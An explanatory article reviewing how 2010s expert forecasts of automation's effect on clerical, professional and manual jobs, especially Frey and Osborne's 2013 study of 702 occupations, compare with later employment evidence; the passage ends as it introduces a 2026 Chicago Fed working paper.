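# How well 2010s expert forecasts of AI's effect on white-collar and manual work held up, and why they missed

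## Which jobs experts expected machines to take first

Automation forecasts are predictions about which kinds of paid work machines will take over, in what order and by when. People have made them for two centuries, but economists, AI researchers, consultancies and pollsters made an unusually large number from about 2010 to 2015, and several of the dates they named have now passed. Much of the argument was about white-collar and manual work. White-collar work is office work, both professional (law, medicine, software) and clerical (records, calls, data entry). Manual work is what people do mainly with their hands and bodies, from factory and construction jobs to driving, cooking and cleaning.

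Only some experts expected machines to take manual jobs first and professional jobs last. The usual account is that they all did, and that chatbots that write essays and code then reversed the order. But labour economists had argued since 2003 that computers threatened bookkeepers more than janitors, and a small minority thought radiologists and stock analysts were in more danger than cleaners and gardeners.

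A forecaster who simply extended the historical record would have expected machines to take over manual work first. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) reports that Bryan Seegmiller of Northwestern University and three colleagues compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with descriptions of the tasks in each decade's jobs. They counted a task as "exposed" when a patented technology closely matched it, meaning that the technology could take over the task, whether or not anyone lost a job. Manual tasks were by far the most exposed from the mid-19th century on, and cognitive tasks began to narrow the gap only around the middle of the 20th.

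### What a forecast can claim

A forecaster can claim that a machine can do some piece of work (capability), that employers will use it for that work (adoption), or that fewer people will hold the job as a result (employment). One of these claims can be right while the next is wrong. For example, US banks widely adopted cash machines, but this did not initially reduce the number of bank tellers.

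In the 1970s, banks introduced cash machines that could do a large part of a teller's job. The number of machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. The number of tellers also rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even though the machines had seemed likely to replace them.

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used research by the economist James Bessen to examine why bank tellers' jobs had survived the cash machine. Cash machines made a branch cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004, the average branch shed over a third of its tellers, but banks, helped partly by deregulation, increased the number of urban branches by over 40 percent, enough to keep total teller employment from falling. Tellers also spent less time counting money and more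 time selling loans and credit cards. Autor warned against treating the case as typical. Tellers fell as a share of all workers, and his figures stop at 2010. Still, a forecaster in 1980 could have been right about both cash machines and banks but wrong about teller employment for thirty years.

It is fairest to score each forecast on the claim its author made. The following sections therefore judge studies of what machines could do by what machines can now do, and predictions of mass unemployment by how many people lost work.

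### The economists' answer: routine work

Autor's view built on a paper he had written twelve years earlier with Levy and Murnane, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks and considered which ones a computer could do. They concluded that computers could do routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow steps explicit enough for a programmer to write down as rules. Driving through city traffic is dull for most adults, but it counted as nonroutine because nobody could spell out the rules for seeing and steering that a driver uses. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell."

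Crossing routine and nonroutine with mental and manual gave them four groups of tasks, each with its own prediction.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytic and interactive tasks** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as bank telling. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make the workers more productive. |
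| **Manual tasks** | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Machines replace much of the labour. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect either way. |

In this scheme, the work at risk is in the left-hand column, which includes both office and factory jobs. Whether someone works at a desk is therefore a poor predictor of their risk.

To test it, Autor and colleagues combined the US Department of Labor's ratings of the tasks in each occupation with census and survey data on who held which job from 1960 to 1998. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they contained and set the 1960 average at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for routine mental tasks had dropped to the 44th percentile, while nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, had climbed to the 62nd. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that adopted computers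 fastest, and they were small in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. However, nonroutine manual tasks, which computers were not supposed to affect, also fell, to the 41st percentile, with most of the decline before 1990. Their formal model largely left out these tasks, so the decline doesn't refute it, but it means their evidence was much better for office work than for manual work.

By 2015 the pattern was known as job polarisation. Well-paid professional work and low-paid service work were growing, while jobs in the middle were shrinking. Autor calculated that four middle-skill groups (sales, office staff, production workers and machine operatives) fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. He expected traditional clerical and factory jobs to keep declining. He thought professionals would keep their advantage in judgement, creativity and persuasion, and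 that cleaners, cooks and home health aides would keep theirs in adapting to the situation at hand. He also predicted that middle-skill jobs would last if they combined routine technical tasks with problem-solving and personal contact. His examples were radiology technicians, plumbers, electricians and some clerical jobs that involve coordination and decisions.

In Autor's own data, growth in professional and managerial jobs had slowed markedly after 2000, a warning sign that computers might have started to replace the people in them. Autor thought this unlikely because firms would then have been investing heavily in computers and software, and in early 2014 that investment was only 3.5 percent of GDP, about the same as in 1995. This was a sensible reading of the previous decade, but it was not evidence of what software would be able to do in the next one.

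The whole forecast also depended on computers needing explicit instructions, a condition that the 2003 paper openly limited to "at present". The authors noted in a footnote that programs able to learn patterns from examples were under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

### The minority that put professionals first

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. People struggle to do the first in their heads and find the second easy, whereas computers could do the multiplication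 in the 1950s but did not match people on the cats until the 2010s. Moravec argued that abstract thought is easier for machines to copy because humans have practised it for perhaps a hundred thousand years, while animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving.

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker predicted that intelligent devices would endanger the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were secure "for decades to come". He was separating expert analysis from the everyday skills of a small child, such as answering a question. His secure group therefore included receptionists, who are clerical workers, although people often remember him as predicting that white-collar work would go before manual work.

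Autor also cited Moravec's paradox, but reached the opposite view from Pinker about professionals. The paradox could not settle their disagreement, which was about what professional work consists of. Pinker thought that an analyst's work was reasoning and that machines are good at reasoning. Autor agreed that formal logic and calculation are easy to computerise, but he considered intuition, judgement and spoken language hard to computerise, like walking and seeing, and thought doctors and managers spent most of their time on these harder tasks.

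Martin Ford, who ran a software firm in Silicon Valley, concluded in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that radiologists, with at least thirteen years of training after high school, were at higher risk from automation "in the near future" than housekeepers, with none. He gave no more specific date. A medical scan arrives in digital form at a known scale and orientation, and the task may be simply to spot something unusual. A housekeeping robot would have to recognise thousands of objects in any position, such as half-open sunglasses tangled up with something else, then pick them up and put them away. Ford called the radiologist's work a "software job" because a good enough program could do it on an ordinary computer with no moving parts. Radiologists' high salaries also gave employers more reason to try to automate it.

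Ford thought some manual workers were safer than others. He considered car mechanics fairly secure. He thought truck drivers were too, for the time being, mainly because the public would not want to share the road with 50-ton driverless vehicles and because their union was strong. But he expected robots to replace supermarket shelf-stackers fairly soon, since the aisles are wide, the floors smooth and the products barcoded, and he worried about 3.5 million cashiers. Like the labour economists, he also expected many clerks to lose their jobs. His reason was that their work consisted of moving information from paper into computers.

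Ford's reasoning was weakest when he moved from what machines could do to how many jobs they would replace. He wrote that if software could do 20 percent of a radiologist's work, employers could immediately do without one radiologist in five. This assumes that the amount of scanning is fixed, but the amount of work can change, as it did for bank tellers. He did allow, in a footnote, that malpractice liability might slow things down. On lawyers, he noted that computers had beaten the world chess champion by searching through millions of moves, and asked why one should not search through every known legal argument in the same way. Language models now produce legal prose, but they learned to do it from enormous quantities of text rather than through that kind of search, so his conclusion has held up better than his reasoning.

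The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He says researchers focus on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, because those are the interesting ones. They neglect the many tasks that are easy for both, like noughts and crosses, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices. The pattern might vanish in a fair sample of all tasks. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until it abruptly stopped being one around 2012. If he is right, the paradox describes what machines could and couldn't do by 1988, and Pinker's prediction about the "decades to come" had little basis.

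### What changed in 2011 and 2012

The forecasts that drew the most public attention followed a short series of AI demonstrations. In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat champion players at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and Google was testing a self-driving car. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processors to train a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to patterns in data, on images from YouTube. The network learned to recognise cats even though none of the images were labelled. Around the same time, neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at recognising objects in photographs.

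These systems mattered to the argument about jobs because no programmer had written out all their rules. In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel traces how opinion changed. In the late 1980s, economists thought computers mainly hurt the less educated. By the early 2000s, their concern had shifted to middle-skill jobs, whose tasks a programmer could codify. After the demonstrations, many commentators thought almost any job was vulnerable, including driving, writing news stories, reading X-rays and all kinds of service work.

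Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, gave this view its best-known form in a 2013 study. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, which they wrote a decade later, describes their reasoning. No programmer could foresee every situation in city traffic, but a computer could infer what a driver would do from records of what drivers had done. Once computers can do that, being nonroutine no longer protects a job. Frey and Osborne thought a job was still protected if it relied on a bottleneck, meaning a human ability that machines would lack for a long time. The bottlenecks were creativity, social intelligence and manual work in unstructured surroundings. Professionals rely heavily on the first two, while many low-paid workers use little of any of them on the job. Frey and Osborne therefore expected machines to take most kinds of low-wage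 work, much of it manual, before professional and creative work. They rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and architects as low risk. Popular retellings refer to this forecast, which was about what machines would be able to do and assumed no "major leaps" in the technology.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two MIT researchers who did much to spread the alarm, are harder to place. They published *Race Against the Machine* in 2011, and in 2012 Brynjolfsson told WBUR, a Boston radio station, that "even technologists are caught off guard" by the pace of change. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), they wrote that there had never been a better time to have special skills or the right education, and never a worse time to have only ordinary skills. That view is closer to Frey and Osborne's than to Pinker's, though a clerk or a packer could have only ordinary skills. They also did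 not expect Moravec's paradox to protect manual workers permanently. According to the magazine Prospect, they thought Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that a person could guide by hand, was "making inroads" against it. The 2014 passage is hard to score because it makes a claim about employment and pay without giving a date or ranking occupations.

Autor was less impressed by the same machines. Watson had named Toronto as a US city during the match it won. The Google car relied on detailed maps prepared by hand and needed its human operator when it met an unexpected detour or a crossing guard, so Autor compared it to a train on invisible tracks. He found learning programs uncannily accurate at times but "typically only so-so". He called the systems of the day prototypes, and granted that they offered a way round Polanyi's problem, since a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone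 to tell it the rules. The specialists he read disagreed about how far such programs would improve. Some expected them to match or pass human ability as computing power and data grew. Others suspected they would only ever be right on average and would miss many of the exceptions that matter most.

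## How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations in 2013

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, treated the machines of 2011 and 2012, which Autor considered prototypes, as a guide to what computers would soon be able to do. They gave each of 702 US occupations a computerisation probability, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was that machines could do the whole job. They derived all 702 scores from yes-or-no judgements about 70 occupations. Occupations scoring 0.7 or more employed 47 percent of American workers, a figure that became the best-known automation forecast of the decade.

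### From 70 judgements to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation. At a 2013 workshop in Oxford's engineering department, they and a group of machine-learning researchers went through O\*NET's task lists for the 70 occupations they felt surest about. For each one they asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task in it, if necessary after employers had simplified the work, and a 0 otherwise.

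Two economists at the University of Melbourne later took the study apart. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 ones, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and loan officers. The 33 zeros included surgeons, lawyers, plumbers and waiters. Coelli and Borland also noted that Frey and Osborne never explained how the group combined its members' opinions. (Some later papers mention 70 experts, but 70 was the number of occupations.)

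Accountants and auditors got a label of 1, which meant that machines could do all 17 tasks O\*NET listed for them. These tasks ranged from checking inventory against the ledgers to interviewing staff and advising managers on changes to the business.

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed measures available for every job. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent the three bottlenecks they thought would limit automation.

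| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Most of the ratings describe how much of an ability the job demands. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates at speed a medium level, and open-heart surgery a high level. O\*NET had 246 such characteristics, and Coelli and Borland found no detailed justification for choosing these nine. Writing or complex problem-solving, for instance, could have represented creativity just as well.

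The scores came from a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical program that predicts the label of a new case from its resemblance to cases with known labels. Each occupation is a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each rating. Occupations that lie close together get similar predictions, and a nearby labelled occupation counts for more than a distant one. The program uses the labels to estimate a hidden quantity, f, which is positive where machines could probably do the job and negative where they probably couldn't. It then turns f into a probability:

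P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2.75 gives 0.94. If an occupation is unlike any of the 70 labelled ones, its probability tends towards 0.5 because the labels contain little information about it. The method can detect patterns that a simple regression would miss, such as a rating that matters only when another one is high.

Accountants scored 0.94, above the 0.7 threshold, so Frey and Osborne counted every US accountant in the high-risk group. They sorted the other occupations the same way and added up the workers in each group, using 2010 employment figures. The high-risk group held 47 percent of US employment, the medium-risk group (0.3 to 0.7) 19 percent and the low-risk group 33 percent.

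Frey and Osborne treated the experts' labels as fallible, so the classifier's scores could differ from the labels it was trained on. Surveyors went from a label of 1 to a score of 0.38. The experts had labelled waiters 0, but the classifier gave them 0.94, the same as accountants. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), a later defence of the study, Osborne and Frey counted the waiters' score as a success for the algorithm because a restaurant chain called Eatsa had since opened without waiters. This is thin evidence, because one chain shows that some customers will do without a waiter, not that a machine can do a waiter's job in an ordinary restaurant.

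Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and checking its predictions against the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. They measured the chance that it would score a randomly chosen "automatable" occupation above a randomly chosen "not automatable" one. Random guessing would score 0.5, while the classifier averaged 0.894 and a simpler linear model 0.827. This showed that the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct. If the experts were wrong about taxi drivers, the classifier would have had to repeat their mistake to get a perfect score.

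### Who came out at risk

Within office work, most clerical jobs scored near the top and most professional jobs near the bottom. Much manual work also scored near the top.

| | Low risk (below 0.3) | Medium risk | High risk (0.7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional work** | Physicians and surgeons 0.004; lawyers 0.035; writers 0.038; application software developers 0.042 | Interpreters and translators 0.38; computer programmers 0.48 | Technical writers 0.89; accountants 0.94 |
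| **Clerical work** | Desktop publishers 0.16 | Customer service representatives 0.55 | Secretaries 0.96; bookkeeping clerks 0.98; data entry keyers 0.99 |
| **Manual work** | Electricians 0.15 | Plumbers 0.35; janitors 0.66 | Heavy truck drivers 0.79; roofers 0.90; restaurant cooks 0.96 |

Occupations with high scores tended to have low pay and less educated workers. Frey and Osborne therefore expected that computers would now remove jobs mainly from the bottom of the pay scale instead of the middle, ending job polarisation. They disagreed with the labour economists most sharply on this point.

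Frey and Osborne wrote that large databases of code might eventually allow programs to write software to a human's specification, and that this approach would probably come to outperform human programmers. Yet application developers scored only 0.042. The classifier used only the nine ratings, and high ratings for originality and social skill were associated with low risk, so the argument about databases of code could not affect the score.

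### What the authors said 47 percent meant

Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take, so by their account the 47 percent describes only what machines could do. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, any of which could slow automation. They also left out new jobs and considered only the mix of occupations that existed in 2010.

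Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that they expected machines could take over the high-risk jobs "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". They called the probability scale "a rough timeline" and wrote that high-scoring occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Despite the paper's disclaimers, saying that machines will replace workers is a claim about adoption and employment.

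Frey and Osborne have since been inconsistent about whether their study was a prediction. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote in 2018, adding that it did not address the pace of change. But Frey also told the New Statesman that it was the "most methodologically solid prediction out there". In their 2018 defence, they argued that 47 percent did not seem extraordinarily high, because agriculture employed over 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. The comparison shows that a change of this size can happen, but farm work took most of a century to shrink that far.

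Frey and Osborne's estimate is most fairly read as a claim about what machines would be able to do by some loose date between 2023 and 2033. They never forecast mass unemployment, but readers who thought the number came with a deadline had some basis for thinking so.

Frey and Osborne also gave a rough timeline, predicting two waves of computerisation. In the first, machines would replace most workers in transport and logistics, the bulk of office and administrative staff, and factory workers, along with many people in services, sales and construction. They expected prefabrication to help automate construction by moving work from building sites into factories, where robots may cope better. Progress would then slow to a "technological plateau", during which better robots would gradually take over installation, maintenance and repair. The second wave would reach managers, teachers, doctors,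 scientists and artists, but only after machines had creative and social intelligence.

Coelli and Borland think the gap between the waves is probably an artefact. The type of model that Frey and Osborne used pushes scores towards 0 or 1, and the workshop had split its labels almost evenly between the two. Together these would put many occupations at each end and few in the middle, whatever machines turn out to do. In their 2018 article, Osborne and Frey had explained the bunching differently. They said that the model classified most occupations with confidence, and that its success with the hidden labels justified this. That argument supports the scores as guesses about what the experts would have said, but not as forecasts of when jobs would be automated. A score of 0.5 meant that the nine ratings gave no clear answer, not that machines would take the job ten years after one that scored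 0.9.

### How much depended on the cut-off and the labels

The method did not require a high-risk cut-off of 0.7, and many workers were in occupations that scored close to it. Janitors (0.66) and maids (0.69) fell just below the cut-off, and carpenters (0.72) were just above it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share of workers using other cut-offs. They left out the self-employed, which raises the share at the original cut-off from 47 to 48 percent.

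| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US employees |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 percent |
| 0.6 | 60 percent |
| 0.7 | 48 percent |
| 0.8 | 43 percent |
| 0.9 | 31 percent |

With a cut-off of 0.9, neither truck drivers nor construction labourers would have counted as high risk. Depending on the cut-off, the headline figure could have been a third of all jobs or nearly two-thirds, based on the same estimates of what machines could do.

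The labels are a more serious weakness, because every score depends on them. Coelli and Borland could not see how anyone who had read the accountants' 17 tasks could call the job fully automatable. Many of the tasks involve interviewing people or interpreting how a company is doing, and in 2019 Coelli and Borland thought interpretation was generally beyond AI. This part of their argument no longer holds, because current language models can read a set of accounts and explain them. But the workshop's question was about state-of-the-art equipment in 2013, which could not do that, so the label was still wrong at the time.

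The experts also had to assume, as part of the question, that the data would be available. In some jobs, collecting that data is much of the work, and somebody or something would still have to do it if machines replaced the workers. The workshop gave a 1 to thirteen occupations that economists class as nonroutine mental work, such as accountants, surveyors and insurance underwriters. Coelli and Borland found that gathering information was at least as important in twelve of them as in the average job.

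Frey and Osborne hoped to limit bias by labelling only the clearest cases. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, objects that this only selects the jobs on which everyone in the room agreed. People with the same training can all be wrong in the same direction. Coelli and Borland suspect that technologists overrate their own technology. If so, the workshop participants did so only for some jobs, because they thought fashion designers, physicists and lawyers were safe.

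In Frey and Osborne's results, jobs that need skilled hands tended to score higher for automation risk, although their own argument implied that these jobs should score lower. They had argued that robots were clumsy and that the main problems of perception and manipulation would probably outlast the next decade or two. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating for manual dexterity was 22 in the low-risk group, 34 in the medium-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. The average rating for originality fell from 51 in the low-risk group to 32 in the high-risk group, as they expected.

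Coelli and Borland found that dexterity had no clear relation to the 70 labels but a strong positive one to the 702 scores. This is probably because jobs that demand skilled hands tend to demand little persuasion or originality, and the classifier had learned to associate that with risk. When they put all nine ratings into a simpler model of the labels, manual dexterity and cramped spaces reduced the risk, but finger dexterity and negotiation increased it, whereas a bottleneck should reduce it. These separate effects are uncertain because the ratings overlap so much. They also point out that a real bottleneck should block full automation by itself, and that it is unclear whether the classifier could represent this.

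This helps to explain why roofers scored 0.90. Working by hand in an awkward place lowered an occupation's score only a little, while not having to negotiate or invent anything raised it a lot. The high scores for manual jobs are therefore poor evidence that robots were about to do them, and they don't even follow from Frey and Osborne's own account of what is difficult for robots.

### Rival estimates

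The best-known challenge came from three economists in Mannheim, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. They argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that machines take over tasks, and that most occupations include some that are hard to automate. Their example, in the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), was bookkeeping clerks, whom Frey and Osborne had scored at 0.98 although most of them do some work face to face.

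Arntz and colleagues therefore used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks individual workers about their tasks at work. They estimated how the tasks American workers reported related to Frey and Osborne's scores, then used that relationship to calculate each worker's risk. Two clerks with the same job title could now get different scores. Only 9 percent of US workers scored above 0.7. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent, with a low of 6 percent in Korea and a high of 12 percent in Austria. The economists added that even these figures were not forecasts of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates some jobs.

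Osborne and Frey raised good objections to the 9 percent estimate, which many people took as a correction of their 47 percent. They complained that the Mannheim model included workers' sex, education and income, so it would rate a woman with a doctorate who drove a taxi as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven one for decades. They also doubted that the work of taxi drivers or cashiers varies much from one employer to another. Where it does vary, they argued, firms can standardise it to suit the machine, much as farms with different soils all adopted tractors.

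Coelli and Borland, who had no reason to defend the 47 percent, also doubted that variation among people with the same job explains much of the gap between 9 and 47 percent. They attributed most of the gap to the survey data, which sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Each group mixed jobs with very high scores and jobs with very low ones, and the survey's questions were not detailed enough to separate them.

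An Austrian study shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) asked 35 machine-learning experts and industry professionals whether algorithms or robots would replace the characteristic tasks of each of Austria's 100 most common occupations "to a significant degree" within ten years. They analysed the answers in two ways. First, following Frey and Osborne, they kept only the occupations on which at least 75 percent of the experts agreed and labelled each one 1 or 0, which put 45 percent of Austrian workers at high risk. Then they scored each occupation between 0 and 1 by the share of experts who had said yes, which put 12 percent at high risk.

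Accountants are an example of how this happens. In Austria, 63 percent of the experts answered yes for them. The yes-or-no version excluded accountants from its training data because the experts were too divided, while the other version used the 63 percent as a training target, which was below the 0.7 line. Training only on clear cases pushes the remaining jobs towards one end or the other, whereas training on shares preserves the experts' disagreement and puts most jobs in the middle. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the second version also drew on more occupations. But the two versions ranked broad occupational groups in nearly the same order, so the order of the jobs deserves more trust than any total. Jobs were also concentrated in the middle in the OECD's 2018 re-estimate, where the median job scored 0.48 and only 14 percent were above 0.7.

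The Austrian experts also ranked manual work differently from the Oxford workshop. Only 3 percent of them expected machines to replace a significant part of what cooks do, and 18 percent expected it for waiters. Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks 0.96 and waiters 0.94, even though their scores were for automating the whole job, which is much harder. The two groups agreed about clerks and, to a large extent, about drivers: 79 percent of the Austrians expected machines to replace a significant part of truck drivers' work. In Stephany and Lorenz's model, long hours of physical work lowered a job's risk of automation.

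In *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), Brandes and Wattenhofer, two computer scientists in Zurich, tried to find out what the scores implied about particular tasks. They estimated the share of each job's time that each task took up, then looked for task scores that met two conditions. The time-weighted average of the task scores in a job had to equal Frey and Osborne's score for that job, and tasks that O\*NET listed as similar had to score as nearly alike as possible, even if they belonged to different jobs.

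The exercise was most useful for finding scores that looked out of place. Brandes and Wattenhofer removed each job in turn and predicted its score from similar tasks in other jobs. For more than half of the jobs, the prediction was within 20 percentage points of the original score, but the score for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 percent to 9 percent. The score for supervisors of factory workers rose from under 2 percent to 83 percent, and after reading the task list, Brandes and Wattenhofer thought the true figure was somewhere in between. They also noticed that programmers (48 percent) and application developers (4 percent) had very different scores although they do many of the same things.

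The task scores are less convincing. For judges, the method rated writing decisions on cases as fully automatable, but researching legal issues and writing opinions on them as impossible to automate. It could only redistribute Frey and Osborne's scores among tasks, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, so it added no independent information about what machines could do.

### How the scores spread

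Other researchers soon applied the scores to other countries by matching American job titles to local ones. Arntz and colleagues cite estimates that about 35 percent of jobs were at risk in Finland, 59 percent in Germany, and between 45 and more than 60 percent across Europe. These researchers assumed that an occupation is equally automatable everywhere, so their estimates differ between countries only because the share of workers in each occupation differs. Coelli and Borland found similar studies of Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Africa, and a World Bank report covering 40 developing countries.

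The Bank of England based projections on Frey and Osborne's study in 2015, and the BBC used it to build a popular tool that let people look up the risk to their own jobs, according to RNZ's *AI poses less risk to jobs than feared*. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers drew on the study in 2016, according to the encyclopedia entry *Carl Benedikt Frey*. The accounting firm PwC combined Frey and Osborne's data with the OECD survey and announced in 2017 that 38 percent of US jobs were at risk by 2030, according to the American Action Forum.

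By 2018, published estimates of the share of jobs at risk included 9, 14, 38 and 47 percent, and all four went back to the same 70 labels from the same workshop. A minister or journalist could have mistaken them for the conflicting judgments of separate groups of experts. Of the studies described here, only the Austrian one asked a new group of experts.

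## What happened to the occupations Frey and Osborne scored

High-scoring occupations have done somewhat worse than low-scoring ones since 2013, and most of the difference comes from clerical work. Far fewer than 47 percent of jobs have disappeared. The US economy added 16 million jobs between 2013 and 2022, according to *Oops* (2022), an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. But total employment is a poor test of the study, because Frey and Osborne did not forecast mass unemployment. Researchers have learned more by testing whether employment grew more slowly in higher-scoring occupations.

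### The first five years

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with official US employment counts for 2013 and 2018. The counts covered 701 of the 702 occupations, all except hunters and trappers. Because many things besides technology change employment, they used an easy test, asking only whether the scores helped at all to explain why some occupations grew faster than others.

Employment in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high risk grew by about 7 percent over the five years, compared with about 11 percent in the rest. If the high-risk label were unrelated to growth, a gap this large would appear by chance about 15 percent of the time. The full scores were more clearly related to growth. On the best-fitting line, growth fell from 13 percent at a score of 0 to a little over 6 percent at a score of 1, and this relationship was unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores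 accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in growth between occupations.

Coelli and Borland then checked whether the scores added anything to what economists already knew. They sorted the occupations into the groups that Autor and colleagues proposed in 2003, routine or nonroutine and mental or manual, and used both the groups and the scores in a regression to explain growth. In effect, this let them compare occupations within the same group, such as two kinds of clerk, and see whether the one with the higher score grew more slowly.

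Within the groups, Frey and Osborne's scores hardly predicted growth. The estimated difference in growth between a score of 0 and a score of 1 fell from 6.6 percentage points to 2.7, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The groups alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation in growth, and adding the scores raised this to 8.4 percent. Starting the comparison in 2010 instead of 2013 led to the same conclusion.

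The scores added little information about a job's prospects beyond the older classification of work as routine or nonroutine, because they largely repeated it. Frey and Osborne had rated 81 percent of employment in routine mental work, which is mostly clerical and sales jobs, as high risk, compared with 12 percent in nonroutine mental work.

The older classification was only half right, however. Over these five years, employment in routine mental occupations, meaning clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1 percent, while employment in each of the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. One of those three was routine manual work, such as assembly and machine operation, which the labour economists had also expected to shrink.

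Coelli and Borland also found mixed support for Frey and Osborne's argument that robots are too clumsy for some work, as distinct from their scores. Employment in the jobs that demanded the least dexterity and the least work in awkward positions grew about 6 percentage points less than in jobs with moderate demands. But employment in the most demanding jobs grew no faster than in the moderately demanding ones.

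### Longer periods and other countries

ITIF extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's score and its loss of jobs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Higher scores tended to go with greater job losses, as Frey and Osborne's argument implied. The scores could account for about 7 percent of the variation, which is the square of the correlation. ITIF overstates the original claim by describing it as a forecast that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of jobs within twenty years, but this does not affect the correlation.

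The European evidence looks similar. Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), from the European Union's agency for vocational training, used only Irish data. The study matched the Oxford workshop's 70 labelled occupations to the broad groups in Ireland's labour force survey and followed each group's share of employment from 2013 to 2018. The groups labelled automatable lost an average of 2 percent of their share, and almost 40 percent of them grew. (The statement on the report's cover that automatable occupations "saw an almost 40% increase" is a mistake.) Groups labelled not automatable generally did better.

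A group's share of employment can fall slightly while its number of workers grows. Total employment in Ireland grew by 23.5 percent between 2012 and 2019, according to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), so a group there could lose 2 percent of its share and still gain workers. The matching was also crude, with sheet metal workers, for example, standing in for everyone in the metal and machinery trades.

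The OECD's study covered 21 countries and used its 2018 risk estimates, which were based on the same 70 labels. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. The OECD concluded that its estimates had predicted growth well. That was true on average, but food preparation assistants, the group with the highest estimated risk, had the second-fastest growth of the 38 groups. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, perhaps because automation made their firms more productive, which increased demand for what they sold.

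Job counts can miss workers who lose their jobs, because an employer may replace one clerk with another who knows the new software. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used monthly records from unemployment offices in every US state for 2010 to 2020 to calculate how likely workers in each occupation were to be drawing unemployment benefits. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1 percent of the variation across occupations, states and months. No measure of automation risk should explain much of it, because unemployment depends heavily on the season and the local economy, but the scores that Arntz and colleagues had published in reply to Frey and Osborne explained 10.7 percent, the most of any single measure.

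### The Chicago Fed study of 2019 to 2024

The most recent evaluation is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in July 2026. The paper argues that machines have overcome much of what Frey and Osborne regarded as bottlenecks. On social intelligence, for instance, it cites a University of Geneva study in which language models scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56 percent. Broady and colleagues therefore set out to examine how jobs had fared under both an old measure of risk and a new one.

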